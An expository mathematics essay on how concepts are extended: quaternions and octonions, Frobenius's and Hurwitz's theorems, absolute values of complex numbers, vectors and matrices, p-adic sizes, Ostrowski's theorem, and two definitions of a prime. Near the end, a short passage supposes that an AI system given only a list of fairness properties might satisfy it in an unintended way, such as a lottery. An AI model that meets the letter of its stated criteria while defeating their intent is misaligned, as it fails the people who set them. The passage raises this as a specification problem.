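If we accept the loss of order, the complex numbers are the only way to extend the real numbers to two coordinates and still have a field, which is a system that obeys the usual laws of addition and multiplication and allows division by everything except zero. *Elementary Real Analysis* (2025) includes a proof that any such field has the same structure as the complex numbers. Every member of the field has the form x + yu, where x and y are real and u is a new number. Then u² also has this form, say p + qu, and completing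 the square gives (u − q/2)² = p + q²/4, which is real. If this square were zero or positive, u − q/2 would be real, and so would u. So the square is negative, and dividing u − q/2 by a suitable real number gives a number whose square is −1.

### Hamilton's search for triplets

We can picture x + iy as the line from the origin of a plane to the point (x, y). To multiply two such lines, we multiply their lengths and add their angles, so multiplying by i rotates a line by a quarter turn. Hamilton wanted to do the same for lines in space, which have three coordinates. Adding these "triplets" was easy. In *Letters describing the Discovery of Quaternions*, he recalled that in early October 1843 his two young sons asked him every morning at breakfast whether he could multiply triplets, and he always had to answer that he could only add and subtract them.

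One natural idea is to keep multiplying lengths and adding angles, which Hamilton had considered in about 1830. He described a line's direction by its angle from the x-axis and its angle around that axis. Let i and j be lines of length 1 along the other two axes. Both are at 90° to the x-axis, so i × i and i × j are both at 180° to it and each equals −1. Their sum is −2. But i + j has length √2 and is also at 90° to the x-axis, so i × (i + j) is −√2, which violates the distributive law. Hamilton found further constructions in 1831 and 1835, and Toader shows that he was dissatisfied with them for the same reason.

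In 1843 Hamilton chose to keep the distributive law. *On the history of negative and complex numbers interpretation* (2020) points out that this law reduces multiplication to a table of products of the basic units. Hamilton set i² = j² = −1, so he only had to decide what ij and ji were.

He also required the length of a product to equal the product of the lengths, which he called the law of the moduli. His letter to his friend John Graves of 17 October 1843, *Copy of a Letter from Sir William R. Hamilton*, sets out how he used it. Squaring x + iy + jz gives

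(x² − y² − z²) + 2xy i + 2xz j + yz(ij + ji)

The first three terms already have the right length, because (x² − y² − z²)² + (2xy)² + (2xz)² = (x² + y² + z²)², so the last term has to disappear. According to his notebook entry of the previous day, published as *Quaternions*, Hamilton first assumed the commutative law, ij = ji. In that case ij must be zero, which he found "odd and uncomfortable". Then he saw that the term would also disappear if ji = −ij, so he assumed this instead and wrote k for ij, leaving open whether k was zero.

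To find out, he multiplied two different triplets:

(a + ib + jc)(x + iy + jz) = (ax − by − cz) + (ay + bx)i + (az + cx)j + (bz − cy)k

For instance, (1 + i)(1 + j) = 1 + i + j + k. Each factor has length √2, so the product should have length 2 and squared length 4. The squared length is only 3 if k is zero, but it is 4 if k is a new direction at right angles to the other three. For any two triplets a + bi + cj and x + yi + zj, the squared length of the product's first three terms falls short of the required value by (bz − cy)², which is the square of the coefficient of k. Hamilton concluded that calculating with triplets required a fourth dimension.

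Hamilton still had to find k². His notebook shows that for a while he thought it might be 1, the value k² = ijij would have if the factors could be rearranged as i²j². But exchanging the middle two factors changes the sign, so k² is −1, as the law of the moduli also requires. The completed rules are ij = k, jk = i and ki = j, and reversing the order of any of these products changes its sign. The rules follow from the formula i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1, which Hamilton cut into a stone on a bridge over the Royal Canal near Dublin on 16 October 1843. His biographer Thomas Hankins doubted parts of this story and reconstructed the discovery without any sudden insight. Van Weerden (2026), in *Marriage and Quaternions*, replies that Hankins misread the chronology of the day and that Hamilton's own reports are consistent.

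### Why three coordinates are not enough

Hamilton's calculation showed that his multiplication rule did not work for triplets. A shorter argument covers every rule that is distributive and associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). If the product of two triplets is always a triplet, then ij = a + bi + cj for some real numbers a, b and c. Multiply both sides by i on the left. The left-hand side becomes i(ij) = (ii)j = −j. The right-hand side becomes

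ai − b + c(ij) = ai − b + c(a + bi + cj) = (ac − b) + (a + bc)i + c²j

Comparing the coefficients of j gives c² = −1, which is impossible for a real number. The argument doesn't assume that ij = ji, so giving up the commutative law would not have made triplets work. It also rules out ij = 0, which Hamilton briefly considered, since i(ij) would be 0 while (ii)j is −j.

Even with a fourth coordinate, the commutative law conflicts with the law of the moduli and with division. If ij = ji, then (i + j)(i − j) = i² − ij + ji − j² = −1 + 1 = 0. The product of two non-zero numbers is then zero, which violates the law of the moduli and makes it impossible to divide by i + j. The bicomplex numbers are a consistent system of this kind, and they are commutative, associative and distributive. Hamilton could therefore have kept all three of these laws in four dimensions if he had given up the law of the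 moduli and division.

### Hamilton's choice and Scheffler's

Hamilton admitted that a product that depends on the order of its factors "might at first seem strange". He gave up the commutative law and kept the distributive and associative laws mainly because those two were useful. As Toader recounts, he thought the calculus of quaternions would be extremely incomplete if it lacked either, and that many of its more advanced applications needed both. He told a friend that his work was "at bottom quite conservative", although it had "a highly revolutionary air".

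Geometry also makes the loss of the commutative law easier to accept. If you give a book on a table a quarter turn clockwise and then tip it a quarter turn away from you, it ends up in a different position than if you do the two turns in the opposite order. Quaternions turned out to describe rotations in space, with the order of the factors matching the order of the rotations, so their multiplication could not be commutative.

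Hamilton told Graves that −1 has infinitely many square roots among the quaternions, one for every direction in space, whereas a complex number other than zero has exactly two complex square roots. The rule that a polynomial equation of degree n has at most n solutions fails for quaternions because it depends on the commutative law.

The German mathematician Hermann Scheffler made the opposite choice in works of 1846 and 1851, developing a calculus of directed quantities in which multiplication is commutative but not, in general, distributive. Hankel knew of this system and, according to Toader, saw no objection in principle to giving up distributivity to keep commutativity.

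No theorem shows that Scheffler was wrong to give up the distributive law, but the loss is serious. Hamilton's idea of adding angles is also commutative, because angles have the same sum in either order. But under this rule, knowing i × i and i × j does not tell us i × (i + j), so we can't multiply lines by multiplying their coordinates. The distributive law is also the only one of the three laws that connects multiplication with addition, so without it the two operations on lines in space are largely unrelated. Giving up the commutative law instead means keeping track of the order of factors, which is a nuisance but leaves most of algebra usable.

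### Octonions and sedenions

Graves liked quaternions but wrote to Hamilton on 26 October 1843 that something in the system still "gravels me". By 26 December he had found a system with eight coordinates, according to *Composition algebras* (2018). Hamilton promised to announce it but did not do so in time, and Arthur Cayley, who discovered the same system independently in 1845, got the credit. The numbers in this system are called octonions. They still allow division by everything except zero, but multiplication is no longer associative. If l is one of the new units, (ij)l = −i(jl), so a product of three factors needs brackets even when their order is fixed.

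A single procedure, the Cayley–Dickson construction, produces all these systems. It turns pairs of old numbers into new numbers by the rule

(a, b)(c, d) = (ac − d\*b, da + bc\*)

Here a star marks the conjugate, which reverses the sign of every imaginary part. Pairs of real numbers give the complex numbers, and pairs of complex numbers give the quaternions. The formula also helps to explain why algebraic properties are lost. With i = (i, 0) and j = (0, 1), it gives ij = (0, i) but ji = (0, i\*) = (0, −i). Quaternions do not commute because conjugation changes complex numbers but not real ones. Similarly, octonions are not associative because quaternions do not commute.

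*The Octonions* explains why this construction does not give an endless sequence of systems with division. The next step, to sixteen coordinates, produces the sedenions, in which two non-zero numbers can multiply to zero. In one common numbering of the units, (e₃ + e₁₀)(e₆ − e₁₅) = 0. *The geometry of sedenion zero divisors* (2024) describes how to construct 84 standard numbers that take part in such products. Because of such products, we can no longer always cancel a common factor, since xy = xz may hold even if x is not zero and y and z differ. The construction continues to 32, 64 and more coordinates, but all the later systems contain the sedenions and so have the same defect.

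| System | Real coordinates | Order that respects arithmetic | ab = ba | (ab)c = a(bc) | ax = b always solvable when a ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Complex numbers | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Quaternions | 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Octonions | 8 | no | no | no | yes |
| Sedenions | 16 | no | no | no | no |

### Frobenius's theorem

The table covers only one construction, but in 1877 the German mathematician Georg Frobenius proved that, under certain conditions, no other construction can do better. Suppose that a system contains the real numbers, that a fixed finite number of real coordinates describes each of its members, and that real factors can move freely within a product. Suppose also that multiplication is distributive and associative and that every non-zero member has an inverse. Then the system has the same structure as the real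 numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions.

The last part of the proof shows why the list stops at four coordinates. If there were a fifth, we could choose a new unit e whose product with i, j or k changes sign when the order is reversed. Moving e past i and then past j changes the sign twice, so e(ij) = (ij)e. But ij is k, and moving e past k should change the sign only once. So ek equals its own negative and must be zero, which is impossible in a system with inverses. This argument doesn't apply to the octonions, because moving e past i and j separately requires the associative law, which they don't satisfy.

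The quaternions are therefore the only system with more than two coordinates that satisfies Frobenius's conditions, and their multiplication is not commutative. Hamilton could not have known this in 1843, but the theorem shows that he had not overlooked a better system of the kind he wanted.

Dropping one of the theorem's conditions allows other systems. The bicomplex numbers qualify if inverses are not required. The fractions p(t)/q(t) formed from real polynomials qualify if the number of coordinates can be infinite, and they even commute. Max Zorn showed that weakening the associative law, so that it has to hold only for products involving at most two different numbers, adds just the octonions. Adolf Hurwitz reached the same four systems by starting from the law about lengths. The theorem does not apply to Scheffler's system because that system is not distributive.

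### Which structure the complex numbers have

Even a forced extension can leave it unclear what we have extended. The mathematician and philosopher Joel David Hamkins asks which structure is essential to the complex numbers. The difficulty starts with i, which algebra defines only as a number whose square is −1, because −i has the same square. If we replace i with −i everywhere, every true equation between sums and products stays true. *Frege, the Complex Numbers, and the Identity of Indiscernibles* illustrates this by noting that a polynomial with real coefficients is zero at x + iy exactly when it is zero at x − iy. When we call i "the" square root of −1, we are therefore picking one of two numbers that we cannot tell apart algebraically.

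One response is that the complex numbers are a plane, in which each number has a real and an imaginary coordinate. Then i is (0, 1) and −i is (0, −1), so their coordinates distinguish them. Another is that the coordinates are only a way of drawing the numbers, and that the structure is a field in which we know which members are real. Exchanging i and −i is then a symmetry of the structure, and the only one besides leaving every number fixed.

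A third response keeps only addition and multiplication, which allows far more symmetries. nLab notes infinitely many "wild" ones, which are not continuous and whose existence depends on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. Some of them exchange √2 and −√2. These two differ algebraically in the real numbers, because only √2 is the square of a real number. In the complex numbers both are squares, so this difference disappears along with the order.

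*Infinitesimals inside the Familiar Field of Complex Numbers* (2026) proves that the complex numbers contain a smaller field with infinitesimals, which are non-zero but, in that field's own order, closer to zero than any positive fraction. This smaller field gives the complex numbers a second absolute value.

The three responses suit different work. Addition and multiplication are enough for solving polynomial equations, but calculus needs distances, which those operations do not determine. The choice also affects what it means for the new numbers to agree with the old ones. A wild symmetry can move real numbers off the real line, so addition and multiplication alone do not determine which complex numbers are the real numbers we started with.

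## Absolute value: from distance on a line to norms and p-adic size

Hamilton's law of the moduli is about the lengths of lines in space. Length extends a simpler concept, the absolute value of a real number, which is its size regardless of sign. We can describe |x| in at least four ways, as x without any minus sign, the larger of x and −x, √(x²), or the distance from x to 0. All four agree on every real number (for −3, they all give 3), so we don't have to choose between them if we work only with real numbers. For complex numbers, vectors and matrices, they give different answers or none.

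### Complex numbers

No order on the complex numbers respects arithmetic, so −3 + 4i is neither positive nor negative and has no sign to drop. In dictionary order, the larger of −3 + 4i and its negative is 3 − 4i, which is not a size. The square-root description also fails, because (−3 + 4i)² = −7 − 24i, whose principal square root is 3 − 4i. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Absolute value* lists |a|² = a² as true only for real numbers.

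The distance from 0 to −3 + 4i still makes sense, and by Pythagoras's theorem it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The square-root description also works if we multiply z by its conjugate z\* instead of by itself, because (−3 + 4i)(−3 − 4i) = 25. A real number is its own conjugate, so √(x\*x) equals √(x²) for every real x.

Only this extension preserves both multiplicativity, |ab| = |a||b|, and the triangle inequality, |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|. Since i⁴ = 1, multiplicativity gives |i| = 1. Take any number z at distance 1 from 0. Its powers are also at distance 1, so their real and imaginary parts lie between −1 and 1, and the triangle inequality gives |zⁿ| ≤ 2 for every n. But |zⁿ| = |z|ⁿ, which would grow without limit if |z| were greater than 1, so |z| is at most 1. The same argument applies to 1/z, so |z| is exactly 1. Every non-zero complex number is a positive real number times such a z, so its absolute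 value must be its distance from 0.

Without multiplicativity, other rules could also extend the absolute value to the complex numbers. One rule adds the absolute values of the real and imaginary parts, so 3 + 4i has size 7. It agrees with the old absolute value on the real numbers and obeys the triangle inequality. However, it gives both 1 + i and its square, 2i, the size 2, while multiplicativity would require the square to have size 4.

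### Three sizes for one vector

A vector in the plane is a pair of coordinates such as (3, 4). For vectors, mathematicians generalized absolute value to the norm. A norm assigns a non-negative number to each vector and has three properties: only the zero vector has norm 0, multiplying a vector by a number c multiplies its norm by |c|, and the triangle inequality holds.

Many different rules satisfy this definition. Here are three norms of (3, 4):

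| Rule | Norm of (3, 4) | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sizes of the coordinates | 3 + 4 = 7 | Walking distance on a grid of streets |
| Take the square root of the sum of squares (the Euclidean norm) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | Distance in a straight line |
| Take the larger of the two sizes | 4 | Time for a crane that moves along both axes at once, at one unit per second |

All three agree with the ordinary absolute value on vectors of the form (x, 0), but they can differ on other vectors. Extending the absolute value to those vectors is an example of what *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord 2024) calls hyperpolation, which means estimating a function at points outside the line or other subspace that contains the known data.

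The choice of norm can change which of two vectors is longer. By the first rule, (3, 4) is longer than (0, 6), but by the other two it is shorter. If rotating a vector must not change its length, only the Euclidean norm works, because we can rotate (3, 4) onto (5, 0), whose length is 5 by all three rules. For questions about limits, we often don't need to choose. The three norms of a vector in the plane never differ by more than a factor of 2, so a sequence of vectors that approaches zero by one of them does so by all three.

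Dropping signs also works for vectors if the result can be another vector, so (3, −4) becomes (3, 4). A version of "the larger of x and −x" gives the same result. Neither (3, −4) nor (−3, 4) is larger in both coordinates, but (3, 4) is the smallest vector that is at least as large as both in each coordinate. Harte (2006), in *The Triangle Inequality in C∗ Algebras*, considers this kind of absolute value in general and shows that it obeys the triangle inequality. This absolute value cannot serve as a length because it is not a single number.

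### Why norms keep the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality needs only addition, which is defined for all vectors. It also limits the error in a sum, so if two measured displacements are each wrong by at most one centimetre, their sum is wrong by at most two centimetres.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One such rule is to add the square roots of the coordinates' absolute values and square the sum. It agrees with the old absolute value on (x, 0) and gives about 13.9 for (3, 4). But it gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) size 1 each and their sum, (1, 1), size 4, so going along two sides of a triangle would be shorter than going straight.

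Multiplicativity has no meaning until we define the product of two vectors, and most uses of vectors don't need one. Requiring a product would therefore exclude most of the cases norms were supposed to cover. Even if we do define a product, a theorem of Hurwitz shows that we can rarely make Euclidean length multiplicative.

In two dimensions we can, by using the product of complex numbers. Squaring the lengths gives the identity

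(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

For example, (1 + 4)(4 + 9) = 65 = 16 + 49. Euler found a similar identity for sums of four squares, which mathematicians forgot until Hamilton rediscovered it through quaternions. Octonions give one for eight squares. Mathematicians then looked for an identity with sixteen squares but did not find one.

Hurwitz explained this failure in 1898. He showed that if the product of two sums of n squares can always be written as a sum of n squares of bilinear expressions, then n must be 1, 2, 4 or 8. Bilinear means that each expression depends linearly on either vector's coordinates when we hold the other vector fixed. This is equivalent to requiring that the product of vectors distributes over addition and that real factors can be moved outside it.

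A small calculation shows that no identity with whole-number coefficients can write the product of two sums of three squares as a sum of three squares. Since 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 21 = 16 + 4 + 1, such an identity would make their product, 63, a sum of three whole-number squares. But a square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8, and 63 leaves a remainder of 7, so three of those remainders would have to add up to 7 or 15, and no three do.

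For the general case, Conrad's *The Hurwitz Theorem on Sums of Squares* uses the fact that multiplying by a fixed vector acts as an n × n matrix. If lengths multiply, there must be n − 1 such matrices that each have the square −I, and swapping any two of them in a product must change its sign. When n is greater than 2, two of these matrices, B and C, satisfy BC = −CB. The determinants of the two sides must be equal, which requires n to be even. A further argument, which counts the ways matrices can satisfy these rules, shows that 2^(n/2 − 1) must divide n. This number is 2 when n is 4 and 8 when n is 8, so both cases are possible. It is 4 when n is 6, which rules out 6, and it is larger than n for every even n above 8. For example, it is 128 when n is 16.

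Hurwitz's theorem still allows a weaker law, under which the size of a product is at most the product of the sizes. Matrices of every dimension obey it if we define the size of a matrix as the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. The product AB applies B and then A, so it can't stretch a vector by more than their two greatest factors multiplied together.

### The absolute value of a matrix

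We can also define the absolute value of a matrix A as another matrix, |A|, which is the positive square root of A\*A. Here A\* is A with its rows and columns exchanged and each entry replaced by its conjugate. A matrix P is positive if P\* = P and the dot product of v with Pv is at least zero for every vector v. As with complex numbers, we multiply by the conjugate version instead of squaring. Squaring would give the nonzero matrix [[0,1],[0,0]] an absolute value of zero, because its square is zero.

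The vector |A|v has the same length as Av for every v. So |A| records how much A stretches each vector and discards the rotation or reflection, much as |z| discards the angle of a complex number z. For a 1 × 1 matrix, |A| is the ordinary absolute value of its entry.

To state the triangle inequality we need to compare matrices, and the usual convention is that X ≤ Y means Y − X is positive. Let A = [[1,1],[1,1]] and B = [[0,0],[0,−2]]. Since A is already positive, |A| = A. Dropping the minus sign gives |B| = [[0,0],[0,2]]. The sum A + B is [[1,1],[1,−1]], whose square is 2I, so |A + B| is √2 times the identity matrix:

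| Matrix | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute values | [[1, 1], [1, 3]] |
| Absolute value of the sum | about [[1.414, 0], [0, 1.414]] |
| Difference | about [[−0.414, 1], [1, 1.586]] |

The triangle inequality requires the difference to be positive. But for v = (1, 0), the dot product of v with the difference times v is the top-left entry, −0.414, so the inequality fails. The reverse inequality also fails, because v = (0, 1) gives 1.586, so neither matrix is less than or equal to the other.

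In *On The Absolute Value of The Product and the Sum of Linear Operators*, Mortad (2017) gives essentially the same example and warns that the notation |A| misleads students into expecting familiar laws. For instance, |A| and |A\*| can differ. When A = [[0,1],[2,0]], they are [[2,0],[0,1]] and [[1,0],[0,2]] respectively. Multiplicativity also fails for this pair, because AA\* is [[1,0],[0,4]], which is its own absolute value, while |A||A\*| is [[2,0],[0,2]].

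Mortad also shows that the triangle inequality and multiplicativity both hold if A and B commute with each other and each commutes with its own star. We can then choose axes along which both matrices multiply each coordinate by a complex number, so the laws for complex numbers apply. Harte uses the identity matrix and [[0,0],[1,0]] to show that it isn't enough for A and B to commute with each other.

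Putting a constant in front of |A| + |B| doesn't fix the inequality either. *Matrix Triangle Inequalities* (Bourin and Zhang, 2026) considers A = [[1,t],[0,0]] and B = [[1,−t],[0,0]]. The top-left entry of |A + B| is 2, but the same entry of |A| + |B| is 2/√(1 + t²). The constant would therefore have to be at least √(1 + t²), which is just over 100 when t is 100 and grows without limit as t grows.

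Robert Thompson found a different repair in 1976. He proved that |A + B| ≤ U|A|U\* + V|B|V\* for some matrices U and V that preserve lengths, so the inequality holds if we first turn |A| and |B| in suitable directions. In the example, we can turn |A| into [[2,0],[0,0]] and leave |B| as [[0,0],[0,2]]. Their sum is 2I, which is greater than √2 · I. The proof follows an argument for complex numbers, whose real part is never greater than their absolute value. The same is true of matrices once we turn |A| suitably.

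If we only need a number, we can avoid the difficulty by using a norm, such as the trace norm, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of |A|. In the example, A and B each have trace norm 2, and A + B has trace norm about 2.83, less than 2 + 2 = 4. Thompson's theorem implies that the trace norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the trace norms, because turning a matrix does not change the sum of its diagonal entries.

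Mathematicians have not settled on one absolute value for every purpose. For a matrix A, Bourin and Zhang see no compelling reason to prefer |A| to |A\*|, and discuss two ways to combine them: averaging the two, or averaging their squares and taking the square root. For [[0,1],[2,0]], the first gives 1.5 times the identity matrix and the second gives about 1.58 times the identity. Both agree with the ordinary absolute value on single numbers. One reason to prefer the second is that it satisfies a triangle inequality of Thompson's kind, which the first does not always satisfy.

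### Hensel's numbers and Kürschák's axioms

Norms and matrix absolute values extend the idea of size to new domains. In number theory, mathematicians also found new ways to measure size on the rational numbers (fractions and whole numbers, positive or negative), which already had an absolute value.

Around 1899 the German mathematician Kurt Hensel introduced the p-adic numbers, where p is any prime. According to the biographical article *Hensel, Kurt*, he modelled them on the power series that describe functions, but the concepts needed to support the new numbers did not yet exist. A simple example for p = 2 is the series 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …. If its sum is s, then s = 1 + 2s, so s = −1. This looks absurd because the partial sums 1, 3, 7 and 15 get further and further from −1. *History of Valuation Theory* (Roquette, 2003) recounts that many mathematicians doubted whether Hensel's numbers really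 existed.

The series makes sense if we measure size by divisibility. We can write any non-zero rational number as pⁿ · a/b, where neither a nor b is divisible by p. Its p-adic size is p^(−n), so numbers divisible by high powers of p are small. The partial sums 1, 3, 7 and 15 differ from −1 by 2, 4, 8 and 16, whose 2-adic sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The partial sums therefore approach −1 by this measure.

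In 1912 the Hungarian mathematician Josef Kürschák stated four axioms for such measures of size, writing ‖a‖ for the size of a:

- ‖0‖ = 0, and every other number has a positive size.
- ‖1 + a‖ ≤ 1 + ‖a‖.
- ‖ab‖ = ‖a‖ · ‖b‖.
- Some number has a size other than 0 or 1.

Multiplying both sides of the second axiom by ‖b‖ gives the usual triangle inequality. The fourth axiom excludes the trivial measure, which gives every non-zero number the size 1.

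Kürschák called a measure of this kind a "Bewertung", or valuation, and meant it to generalise absolute value. But Roquette shows that Kürschák took the axioms from the properties of a function that Hensel had defined for p-adic numbers in 1907. That is why the axioms admitted p-adic sizes. However, all four axioms also hold for the ordinary absolute value, and someone who knew only the absolute value could easily have written the same list.

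With the axioms in place, Kürschák could construct the p-adic numbers by the method Georg Cantor had used for the real numbers. Cantor started with sequences of fractions whose terms get ever closer together, and added a number for each sequence to approach. Kürschák did the same but measured closeness p-adically. Abraham Fraenkel, who was working with Hensel, published a different set of axioms for p-adic numbers at about the same time. Roquette reports that Fraenkel's paper is now completely forgotten, whereas Kürschák's opened a new branch of mathematics.

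### Four sizes of the number 6

Since 6 = 2 × 3, it has one factor of 2, one factor of 3 and no other prime factors. Its 2-adic size is therefore 1/2, its 3-adic size is 1/3, and its p-adic size for every other prime p is 1. The ordinary absolute value of 6 is 6. Multiplying all these sizes gives 6 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 × … = 1.

The product is 1 for every non-zero rational number, a fact known as the product formula. MacTutor's *József Kürschák* lists some p-adic sizes of 20/11: 1/4 for p = 2, 1 for p = 3, 1/5 for p = 5 and 11 for p = 11. Together with the ordinary size, 20/11, they again multiply to 1. To prove the formula, we only need to check −1 and the primes, because sizes are multiplicative and every non-zero rational number is a product or quotient of these. The number −1 has size 1 by every measure. A prime p has ordinary size p, p-adic size 1/p, and size 1 by all the other measures.

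P-adic size satisfies a stronger condition than the triangle inequality. The p-adic size of a sum is never larger than the larger of the two p-adic sizes being combined, because any power of p that divides two whole numbers also divides their sum. Adding 1 to itself repeatedly therefore never produces a number of p-adic size greater than 1, whereas the ordinary absolute value of the total eventually exceeds any limit.

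Multiplicativity depends on p being prime. If we count factors of 10 instead, 4 and 25 both have size 1, but their product, 100, has size 1/100. The Czech mathematician Karel Rychlík used measures of this kind in 1916, keeping only the weaker law that ‖ab‖ is at most ‖a‖ · ‖b‖.

### Ostrowski's theorem

In a paper dated April 1916, Alexander Ostrowski, a former student of Hensel's, determined every measure on the rational numbers that satisfies Kürschák's axioms. Each is a power of either the ordinary absolute value or a p-adic one. Raising every size to the same positive power, as in √|x|, doesn't change which of two numbers is larger, so mathematicians usually count these powers as the same measure. Counted this way, the only measures are the ordinary absolute value and one p-adic absolute value for each prime.

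Conrad's proof in *Ostrowski's Theorem for Q* has two cases. In the first, some whole number has size greater than 1. Conrad writes a whole number n in base m, uses the triangle inequality to bound its size, then replaces n with nᵏ for larger and larger k, which makes the constants in the bound irrelevant. This shows that ‖n‖ must be nᵗ for some fixed t. The same trick with powers determined the absolute value of a complex number.

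In the second case, no whole number has size greater than 1. Let p be the smallest positive whole number whose size is less than 1. It must be prime, because if it were a product of two smaller numbers, both would have size 1 and so would p. Suppose some whole number m not divisible by p also had size less than 1. Then high enough powers of p and m would both have size less than 1/2. These powers have no common factor, so some whole-number multiples of them add up to 1. Multiplying by a whole number can't increase a size, so the two multiples would each have size less than 1/2 and their sum would have size less than 1, but the sum is 1, which has size 1. So every whole number not divisible by p has size 1, and the size of any other number depends only on how many factors of p it contains.

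Under the definition used so far, the p-adic sizes are not extensions of absolute value, because they disagree with it on the old cases. For example, 8 has a greater ordinary size than 3 but a smaller 2-adic size. Kürschák's list of properties preserves the familiar laws without requiring the familiar values. Requiring just one of those values, ‖2‖ = 2, leaves only the ordinary absolute value. This excludes every p-adic size, since each gives 2 a size of at most 1, and every power of the ordinary absolute value except the absolute value itself.

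Number theorists had good reason not to add this requirement. The circle x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many points, but none with two rational coordinates. If there were one, we could write it as (a/c, b/c), where a, b and c are whole numbers with no factor common to all three, and then a² + b² = 3c². A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so a² + b² is divisible by 3 only if a and b both are. Then 9 divides 3c², so 3 also divides c, which contradicts the choice of a, b and c.

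The equation x² + y² = 3 has no rational solution. The 3-adic size of x² + y² is always an even power of 3 when x and y are rational and not both zero, but the 3-adic size of 3 is 1/3, an odd power of 3. We can't detect this with ordinary distance, because there are rational points as close to the circle as we like. Helmut Hasse showed that if an equation of this kind has a solution in the real numbers and in the p-adic numbers for every prime p, it has a rational solution. In Conrad's view, Ostrowski's theorem explained in retrospect why Hensel's idea was natural.

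### Lists of properties for values

We could try to define a value the way Kürschák defined size, by listing properties that hold in familiar cases. For fair division, the list might be that the division doesn't depend on people's names, that nobody would rather have another person's share, and that nothing is wasted. Cutting a cake into equal slices satisfies the list. If a chance of winning counts as a share, so does a lottery that gives each child the same chance of winning the whole cake. Most parents would think this is a bad way to divide a cake, but a lottery may be the best method available for something that can't be divided, such as a single bicycle.

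Like a p-adic size, the lottery satisfies the properties, disagrees with the original concept on an old case, and is useful elsewhere. Mathematicians can use every measure of size at once, and the product formula connects them, but someone with one cake has to choose one way to allocate it. An AI system that had only the list of properties might hold the lottery and still be following its instructions.

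An obvious remedy is to give the system examples as well as properties, as we did by requiring ‖2‖ = 2. We know one example is enough for absolute value because Ostrowski's theorem lists all the alternatives. We have no such list for fairness, so we can't tell how many examples would be enough, or whether the remaining alternatives would give the same answers in new cases.

If a list of properties conflicts with our judgement about a familiar case, the list may be missing something, or the judgement may be mistaken. Mathematicians didn't have to choose between the two with Hensel's numbers, because 8 is larger than 3 in the ordinary sense and smaller in the 2-adic sense, and they could keep both senses. But when a value has to guide a single decision, somebody must decide whether to trust the list or the judgement.

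## Prime numbers and infinite size: when equivalent definitions come apart

Some descriptions of absolute value stop making sense outside the real numbers, which leaves fewer to choose from. "Prime number" and "same size" are harder to extend because each has two definitions that agree in the original domain and still make sense in a larger one, but give different answers there.

### Two definitions of a prime

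Schools teach that a prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself. If a prime divides a product, it also divides at least one of the factors. We can call this the product property. The number 6 lacks it, because 6 divides 4 × 9 = 36 but divides neither 4 nor 9.

Textbooks disagree about which of these is the definition. Gibbons, in *What is a prime, and who decides?*, compares two algebra books. One defines primes by their divisors, and the other defines them by the product property. Each book then uses the other's approach to define the polynomials that correspond to primes.

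For whole numbers, it makes no difference which definition we use. Suppose p has the product property and p = ab. Then p divides a or b, say a, so a = pc for some c. This gives p = pcb, so cb = 1 and b is 1. So p can't be split into smaller factors.

Conversely, suppose p can't be split and divides ab but not a. Then p and a have no common factor other than 1, so some multiples of them add up to 1, say px + ay = 1. Multiplying by b gives pbx + aby = b. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides b.

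The first argument uses little more than cancelling a common factor. The second depends on a special fact about whole numbers: if two of them share no factor larger than 1, some multiple of one and some multiple of the other add up to 1.

### Two factorisations of 6

Consider the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, possibly negative or zero. In this system

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

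Ordinary whole numbers can also have two factorisations. For example, 36 is both 4 × 9 and 6 × 6, but both break down into 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. To see whether the factors of 6 break down further, we can use the norm a² + 5b². This is the square of the number's absolute value, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms.

Only 1 and −1 have norm 1. They divide everything, so we ignore them as factors, just as we ignore the 1 in 6 = 1 × 2 × 3. Any other way of splitting one of the four factors would need the following norms:

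| Number | Norm | Norms its factors would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 and 3 |
| 1 + √−5 | 6 | 2 and 3 |
| 1 − √−5 | 6 | 2 and 3 |

But no number in the system has norm 2 or 3, because the norm is a square if b is zero and at least 5 otherwise. So none of the four numbers splits further. Mathematicians call such numbers irreducible.

But none of the four has the product property. If one number divides another, its norm divides the other's norm. The norm of 2 is 4, which does not divide 6, the norm of both 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5. So 2 divides neither of them, although it divides their product. The same goes for 3, because its norm, 9, does not divide 6. And 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 each divide 2 × 3 but neither 2 nor 3, since 6 divides neither 4 nor 9.

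The proof for whole numbers fails at the step about multiples. The numbers 2 and 1 + √−5 have no common factor apart from 1 and −1, but a multiple of one plus a multiple of the other never equals 1. In a multiple of 2, both coefficients are even. Multiplying 1 + √−5 by c + d√−5 gives (c − 5d) + (c + d)√−5, whose coefficients differ by 6d, so they are both even or both odd. Any sum of such multiples therefore also has coefficients that are both even or both odd, but the coefficients of 1 are 1 and 0.

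Some numbers in the system, such as √−5, still satisfy both definitions. It is irreducible because its norm, 5, is prime. It divides a + b√−5 exactly when 5 divides a. The product of a + b√−5 and c + d√−5 has first coefficient ac − 5bd, which is divisible by 5 only if a or c is, so √−5 divides the product only if it divides one of the factors.

Neither definition agrees with the old one on all the old cases. The number 5 is no longer irreducible, because it equals −(√−5)², and 2 no longer has the product property. A reader's comment under Gibbons's column quotes the mathematician Harold Edwards on Leopold Kronecker, who built a rival theory around greatest common divisors instead of primes. Kronecker chose greatest common divisors because we can define them so that they stay the same when we enlarge the number system.

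### Why "prime" went to the product property

In general algebra, "prime" now means a number with the product property, and "irreducible" means one that fits the school definition. LessWrong's *Prime number* calls this confusing, and it does seem backwards, since schools teach the definition of "irreducible" as the definition of "prime".

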